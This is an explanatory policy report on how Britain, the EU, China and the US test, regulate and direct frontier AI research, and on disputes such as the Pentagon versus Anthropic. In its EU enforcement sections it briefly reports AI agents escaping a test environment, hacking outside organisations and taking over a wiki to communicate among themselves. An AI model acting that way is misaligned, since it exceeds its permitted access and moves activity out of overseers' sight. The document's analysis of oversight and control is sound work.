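UK AISI is part of Britain's technology ministry. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". But the institute is not a regulator and can't force developers to give it access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let it test their new models before release. The institute got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon afterwards.

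The institute has made up for its lack of legal power partly with money and skill. AISI says it gets £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. A company that hands over a model can therefore expect useful findings in return. Some senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which helps with the testing but raises the same worries about trade secrets as in Washington.

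On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute and the Home Office also set up a joint team on criminal misuse. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. Britain wants the companies' business as well as their cooperation, which gives ministers some reason to avoid a public quarrel over a bad test result.

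The institute has close links to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. In September 2025 the institute and the centre published advice on rewarding people who find ways round a model's safeguards. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director that December, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. GCHQ has said it has access to Mythos through the institute. Outsiders can only infer the rest, including whether GCHQ supplies secret test questions and how many of the raw results it sees.

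Britain formed its partnership with the American institute in April 2024, almost five months before the institute had agreements with any developer. The two have since jointly tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. Two teams with different tasks are more likely than one to notice a faulty test set-up.

UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and has been more stable in recent years, and it still publishes hacking results for American models by name. Its main weakness is that foreign companies own the models it most needs to test. The institute can do little if the White House insists on reviewing those models first, or cuts off exports as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

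### What the EU can demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

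The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in sequence. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

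The right of access goes much further than the published descriptions of the American agreements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including more access than the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off any logging of what they do. This partly solves the problem of testing on a company's servers, where its engineers could otherwise read the test questions, but officials would still have to trust that the logging was off.

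Companies also get some protection. Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers can normally read the evidence. Executive Order 14409 gives no such rights to a developer that disagrees with the NSA's classified decision about its model.

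The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, a few days before enforcement began. Most attention went to its delays for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The main deadline for these systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the start of enforcement, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most products that a company builds on its own model.

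### Does the EU's power reach unreleased models?

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, but the Act's definition of those models excludes any that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The law therefore doesn't clearly support the claim in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in Europe. The Commission may want to go further. Its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of July 2026 promises to build up Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, though that capacity would not in itself give the Commission a right to demand the models.

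In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers object that the Act exempts testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also concludes that the hack probably falls outside the duty to report, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

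The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale, a duty that would mean little if the law ignored everything before launch. The exemption is also harder to invoke if a company is testing a model it already sells. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a product for its intended purpose, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers. The Commission therefore has a better case for asking how a company contains its agents than for demanding an unreleased model to test.

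The reporting duty has a similar gap between text and practice. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives them two days for a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has filed a report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki and using it to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the duty worked.

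### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but Euronews reported that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By 24 November, the office was asking for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what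 companies declare about themselves.

A staff shortage may be one reason for the slow pace. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), though they are advisers with other jobs. Another reason may be fear of American retaliation. After Brussels fined Google in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs.

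The AI Office also has no intelligence service to draw on. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for defence or national security. No published document describes a regular flow of secret reports from national agencies to the AI Office. Some reports may reach it informally, but its evaluators probably know less about how foreign hackers work than their counterparts at the NSA or GCHQ.

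Before the law took effect, European officials spent months seeking access to Mythos. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson who warned that once enforcement began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The threat of enforcement may have helped, although Anthropic was also adding partners elsewhere.

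CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the EU had been "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and said the Fable 5 shutdown proved that Washington could block access overnight. The AI Act gives the EU a legal claim against Anthropic, but it doesn't bind the US government. If US export controls forbid Anthropic to share a model, sharing it would still be illegal in the United States even if the EU fined the company for withholding it.

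The EU's arrangement is still better than the American one in two respects. A company that refuses an evaluation of a model it sells in Europe risks a fine, and it knows in advance what procedure officials must follow. The American arrangement gives testers some models a month before anyone else has them, and it has people who understand spying.

### China registers services before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, runs the system. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

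A company first tests its own service against an official standard. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse 95% of them. The standard lists 31 risks, from undermining "core socialist values" to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company sends its report to a provincial office, officials run their own tests, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had visited developers' offices to question their models, and that the process could take months.

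These pass marks suit a test of embarrassing or forbidden speech but would be far too low for weapons, since a model that gave usable advice on nerve agents one time in 20 could still pass. The 2024 version of the standard listed models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons as risks companies should pay attention to, but it included no test for any of them.

Other Chinese bodies do test for such dangers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, links universities, state research institutes and laboratories. One of its members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in 2025. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks and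 self-replication, and found that none had crossed its "red lines". It also builds its own models, so it has a conflict of interest similar to the NSA's. No public rule requires developers to give the association or the laboratory unreleased models, or lets either body stop a launch.

Much less is known about AI developers' links to Chinese intelligence. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and rules from 2021 make technology suppliers report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Under these laws, the security services could presumably get a developer's model or test results if they asked. There is no public evidence of how often they ask, or whether they run classified hacking tests like the NSA's. Published documents cannot show whether a secret Chinese programme is large or barely exists.

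The registration rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. As written, they would let a company upload a model's weights for foreign users without a security assessment, though officials could presumably still stop it informally. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. The announcement was only a plan, but if the standards cover dangerous abilities, China could have compulsory frontier testing before the United States does.

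China's approach has advantages over the American one because it is compulsory, covers small companies as well as famous ones, and applies before launch. But it mixes safety with political control, and a company has little hope of challenging a refusal in an independent court. The authorities also publish the names of registered services but not how they performed.

### Heron in London, Brussels and Beijing

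Suppose Larkfield wants to offer its fictional model Heron in Britain and the EU from 7 April 2027, and later in China. American frontier developers don't offer their main services in mainland China, so the example also assumes that Larkfield finds a Chinese partner and that Washington allows the deal. As before, the American government's 30 days end on 10 March.

| | First official notice | First chance to test | What officials may demand | Can they stop the release? |
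|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Whenever Larkfield chooses | From about 10 March, if Larkfield agrees | Nothing by law | No |
| European Union | Probably September 2026 | 7 April, on the plain reading of Article 92 | Documents, weights, source code and employee-level access | Yes, within the EU, if there is an urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act |
| China | When the partner applies | Before the Chinese launch | Access to the service, and explanations of its training data and algorithms | Yes, for the public in mainland China |

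The European Commission hears about Heron first. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations. If Larkfield reserved its computers on 1 September 2026, its notice was due by 15 September, almost five months before American officials get the model. But the notice only describes the model and doesn't provide access to it, so the AI Office may know about Heron for half a year without being able to query it.

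Of the three, Britain would probably test Heron first, in the four weeks after the American review, so Larkfield would have time to fix whatever the testers found. If Larkfield ignored a serious finding, the institute could warn ministers and publish its results, but Heron would still go on sale.

The Commission could do more on the day of release. Under the July regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that Larkfield has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. A British test result could supply part of that evidence. Officials may be able to use this power just before the launch, since the regulation includes the word "preventing" in relation to a model reaching the market, but Larkfield's lawyers would argue that the Act doesn't yet apply.

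China has the firmest control and would probably see Heron last. Larkfield could not sensibly give Chinese officials a model that the NSA was still examining, so its partner would apply after April and might wait months. The CAC could then refuse the application, perhaps because of Heron's answers about Taiwan, even if Heron posed no hacking risk. A refusal would not stop a Chinese hacker from using Heron through a foreign account.

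### Why allies struggle to share secret findings

An American agency's finding about Heron might help protect a water company in Bristol or Lyon, but the agency normally can't share it without the consent of every service that contributed. If three services contributed, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing within a month, the chance that all three agree within that month is 0.8³, or about 51%.

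American law also forbids sharing nuclear findings that count as Restricted Data with another country without a formal agreement. Britain has had one since 1958, so its weapons scientists could discuss a model's bomb design with the Americans. The European Commission has no comparable agreement. It does have one with Washington for other classified information, so the obstacle there is more a matter of trust. American officials may wonder how many people in 27 member states would see a report, and whether any of them would want to help a European rival such as France's Mistral.

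The EU's rules on treating companies fairly make the problem worse. If the Commission used a secret American finding to fine Larkfield, it would normally have to give the company the documents behind its case, with confidential parts removed. The regulation also lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. An intelligence agency that wants to protect a hacking technique will be reluctant to let its report become evidence.

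UK AISI lists sharing findings with allies among its aims, but it has to respect the terms on which a company gave it a model. Larkfield might let the British and American institutes share their findings about Heron with each other but object to their sending the same findings to a regulator that can fine the company.

Tear lines can also help allies share warnings. The US government could tell Lyon's water company, through the French cyber agency, that Heron can take over a certain type of control system and that one change of settings prevents it. The French would have to trust the conclusion, but they could test the fix themselves.

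Cooperation is easiest on models that anyone can download. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise of the international network of testing bodies. They tested the general knowledge and multilingual ability of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. They did not need any company's permission or secret questions, and they found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores. China does not belong to the network, but its laboratories can download the same models and repeat the tests. A shared way of measuring Chinese and American open-weight models would be a modest start, and neither government would have to share secrets with the other.

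## How far the state can direct private research

Most of the cooperation described so far concerns finished or nearly finished models. In late 2026 the NSA reportedly went further and asked American companies to pause a line of research, though few laws would have let it order a pause.

### Seven roles, from observer to owner

The table ranks the roles a government can have in private AI research by how much control each gives the government. A government can have several roles at once, as the United States does.

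| Role | What the state does | Main US legal tool | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Learns what companies are building | Information demands under the Defense Production Act | President Trump revoked the order that applied them to frontier models |
| Tester | Examines models | Access agreements, Executive Order 14409 | Companies may refuse |
| Supplier of secrets | Shares intelligence and weapons knowledge | Clearances and nondisclosure agreements | They protect the government's secrets, not a company's own discoveries |
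| Customer | Buys models on its own terms | Procurement law | Companies may decline to sell |
| Gatekeeper | Blocks exports or publication | Export Control Reform Act, Invention Secrecy Act | Neither stops Americans from doing research in private |
| Director | Sets priorities or takes first call on capacity | Research contracts, Defense Production Act | The act suits existing products better than new research |
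| Owner | Holds shares, laboratories or models | Purchase, or seizure with compensation | Seizure generally needs authority from Congress |

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before its other work. If the Defense Department placed such an order for Heron, the invented model, when Larkfield's computers were already full, Larkfield would have to serve the military before its other customers.

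It is much less clear that officials could make Larkfield train a different version of Heron. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Larkfield could argue that its limits on how customers use Heron are among those terms. The government could reply that the act would be worthless if suppliers could escape it by writing restrictive contracts.

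Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. If the Commerce Department controlled a training method, Larkfield might need licences before some of its engineers could work on it. Export controls can also stop domestic use, as happened when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026. But the rules generally exempt published information, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

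Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The order can cover work that received no public money. Agencies can renew it every year, and an inventor who breaks it risks up to two years in prison. More than 6,000 such orders are in force. But an order can follow only from a patent application, and AI developers keep many of their methods as trade secrets. Nobody can patent pure mathematics either, so the act would miss some of the discoveries that worry officials most.

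In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for subsidies it had already promised, but it got no seat on the board. Taking over an unwilling company would be harder. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress.

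### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer seems to have little power over a supplier that can decline to sell. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested how far it could go beyond the powers of a customer.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

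In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

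Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The department's best argument is that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its supplier won't object partway through a lawful operation. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the department must be able to make demands of a supplier on which its missions depend.

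Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer later told an appeals court that the department could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

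The department has a good case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, but that doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude to run its payroll. Such a ban doesn't give a commander any more certainty. It takes business away from a developer that refuses the department's terms, and other developers can see that happen.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

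On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the two judges in the majority looked at what Anthropic does and did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind saboteurs who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but the dissent supports its concern.

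The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

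The NSA is part of the same department, so a company that gets an informal request from it now has reason to wonder about the consequences of refusing.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A large quantum computer could do this quickly, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

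AI has become good at looking for shortcuts through such problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them before relying on them.

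On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies are now rushing to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

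VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking to officials since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, he writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The government's first public warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries as a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off. A bank deciding how fast to replace its systems would want to know how soon the danger will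 arrive, but outsiders can't check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green's post on the July findings, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys, but there is no code to run for the December findings.

### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

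In its 8 December statement on foreign spying, the NSA said it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", as Lotz reported, but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The denial and the Times report may both be accurate, because an official could believe that stopping one project does not slow technology in general. In their joint statement, the companies defended testing what models can do in cryptography and did not mention a pause. That would be consistent with the companies refusing a pause or with both sides agreeing to keep one quiet.

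If the agency wanted to stop the research, asking the companies to stop was probably its best option. It can't simply classify a discovery that a private company made with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act would apply to either company only if it sought a patent. Export rules cover some code-breaking tools and could keep the findings from foreigners, but they would not stop Americans from continuing the work. The Defense Production Act gives the government a claim on what companies produce, so it is a poor basis for forbidding mathematical research.

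The small team could change this, because officials could argue that the classification rules cover any results the NSA guided or supplied data for. A company that joined the team as a courtesy might later be unable to publish its own results.

### Would a pause help?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued in *Fortune* that week for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research. She reasoned that adversaries can make the same discoveries, so nobody should assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

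Whether she is right depends on how a rival would get the attack. Let a be the chance that the rival finds it independently within a year, and t the chance that it steals the attack from an American laboratory that continues the research. If these are independent, the rival's chance of having the attack is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − t)

A pause that removed the risk of theft would cut this to a, the chance that a rival makes the discovery independently. In an invented example, if a is 20% and the chance of theft, t, is 10%, a pause lowers the total chance from 28% to 20%. If a is 60%, the pause lowers it only from 64% to 60%. A pause is therefore most useful when the discovery is hard to repeat. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that other developers with similar models could do so too. But if a complete attack needs as much computing power as VandeHei's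 account implies, few rivals could carry one out soon.

A short pause also buys little time for data that must stay secret for long. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expresses the danger as an inequality:

x + y > z

In this formula, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the current encryption, and z is the number of years before an enemy can break it. If a hospital must protect records for ten years and needs three to change its systems, it is already too late unless the current encryption holds for 13 years. A six-month pause would add at most half a year to z.

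The case for a pause is strongest for attacks on older algorithms. Defenders already know they should replace these, so they learn little from a better attack. Research on the post-quantum standards is more useful to them, because if companies find a flaw now, they may avoid moving the whole internet to a weak standard. The public accounts describe a request about cryptography research in general. If it was that broad, it would have delayed the research on post-quantum standards, which defenders need most.

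### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

The NSA faced a similar argument over cryptography in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Until then the agency had largely had cryptography research to itself. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, that publishing such work might break arms export rules. He did not mention his employer. That October Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers worried that the students could not withstand a prosecution.

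In 1978 the government also imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked academics to help find a compromise, and the American Council on Education convened a study group.

In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

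Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and others refused on principle. The agency seldom objected to publication, and the practice gradually faded as the field grew. A case from 1989 shows how weak it had become. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and the activist John Gilmore obtained one and posted it online.

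A less famous precedent is closer to the events of 2026. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and its researchers discovered a powerful attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it and kept it secret. For more than 15 years, other designers had built ciphers without knowing about a serious weakness.

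Restraint worked at IBM because the company employed everyone who knew the secret, but it failed among academics, whose careers depended on publishing. Today's AI companies resemble IBM in that they employ the researchers, already keep many results secret and want the government's goodwill. But the NSA can't expect another 15 years of secrecy when several companies have models that can search for the same attack.

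### The case for a state-led project

Some people think the government should do far more than make requests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2027 or 2028. He imagined companies joining more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin, while a few hundred core researchers worked in a secure facility.

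In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The proposal was less drastic than that name suggests. Companies would get multiyear contracts, and the AI industry would get the highest priority rating for supplies under the Defense Production Act. The state would become a very large customer and partly direct the work, but private firms would keep their laboratories.

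Security is the best reason for a state-led project. Aschenbrenner doubts that any start-up can protect a superintelligent model from a determined foreign intelligence service. But state control doesn't guarantee secrecy. The Manhattan Project had military guards and censored mail, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. One project would be easier to guard than five companies, but a single spy inside it could steal all of its secrets. The government could also demand better security through contracts, without merging the companies.

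The need for public money is a weak reason for the state to direct private AI research. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres.

A merger could pool computers, though. Suppose three equal companies combined theirs, so that one training run could be three times as large. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, a threefold increase is worth

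ln 3 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.73 years

or about nine months, and the project would gain this only once. Anthropic alone took 18 months to get its facility clearance. If a state project kept researchers waiting half that long, it would lose the lead it had gained, and it might lose many foreign researchers for good.

### Rivals abroad and power at home

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a US Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI. They argue that China would not let the United States build a decisive weapon unopposed, and that a huge desert facility would be easy to find and attack. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

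Researchers at RAND replied that this deterrent would be much less reliable than the nuclear one, because governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to success or whether sabotage has worked. This weakens the strategy of deterrence, but it doesn't make a Manhattan Project for AI safer, because a government that can't tell how close its rival is may strike too early. The same danger would exist if private companies led the race, though a national project would make the state's intentions harder to deny. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, rivals have every reason to stop the project, and citizens have reason to fear whoever controls it.

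*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help leaders seize power. Such leaders normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems could replace these people. The danger grows if someone secretly trains a model to be loyal to one person, or if only a few people have access to the best models. A single national project would restrict access in this way almost by design.

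Aschenbrenner's answer is that private companies are no safer, because a chief executive with superintelligence would face few checks, whereas a president faces courts, Congress and elections. The dispute over Claude offers some support to each side. Anthropic could refuse to permit mass surveillance because it was a separate company, and officials in a government laboratory would have found it harder to refuse. A court then restrained the president, which is the kind of check Aschenbrenner describes, but a higher court deferred to the Pentagon a month later.

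The evidence supports keeping several competing developers under strict security rules rather than merging them into one national project. The benefits of merging look small or temporary, and the damage could be permanent if the wrong people controlled the project. Clear evidence that foreign intelligence services were regularly stealing frontier models would weaken this conclusion, because a lead held by private companies would then protect nobody.

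### Where the Genesis Mission fits

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train models and run AI agents to work on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. This is a different kind of undertaking from the Manhattan Project, which Trump compared it to in ambition. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

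The state owns and directs the government's part of this work and is a customer or partner for the rest. It doesn't tell OpenAI what to study in its own laboratory. The mission could still make a later government takeover easier, because it creates secure computers, shared data and working relationships that a national project would need. But universities and companies have worked with the national laboratories for decades without losing control of their other research.

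### Does cooperation turn into control?

Government control over AI companies appeared to grow steadily during 2026. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. In October the Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". By December the government was reportedly making requests about research itself. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the ban on mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 limits the government less than it appears to. However, he names no models, and the White House has denied that companies need its permission.

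Other events suggest that the state has limited power to direct private research. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks, cut its maximum testing period from 90 days to 30, and left open-weight models alone. The review of cryptography papers never became compulsory.

It is also hard to tell whether a government is intervening because it wants more control or because it is reacting to danger. Models became much better at hacking and mathematics during 2026, so even a government with no wish to expand its power might have intervened more. If officials restrict a model because it can do something new, they should ease the restrictions once anyone can download a model that does the same. Keeping the restrictions after that would be good evidence of a slide towards control.

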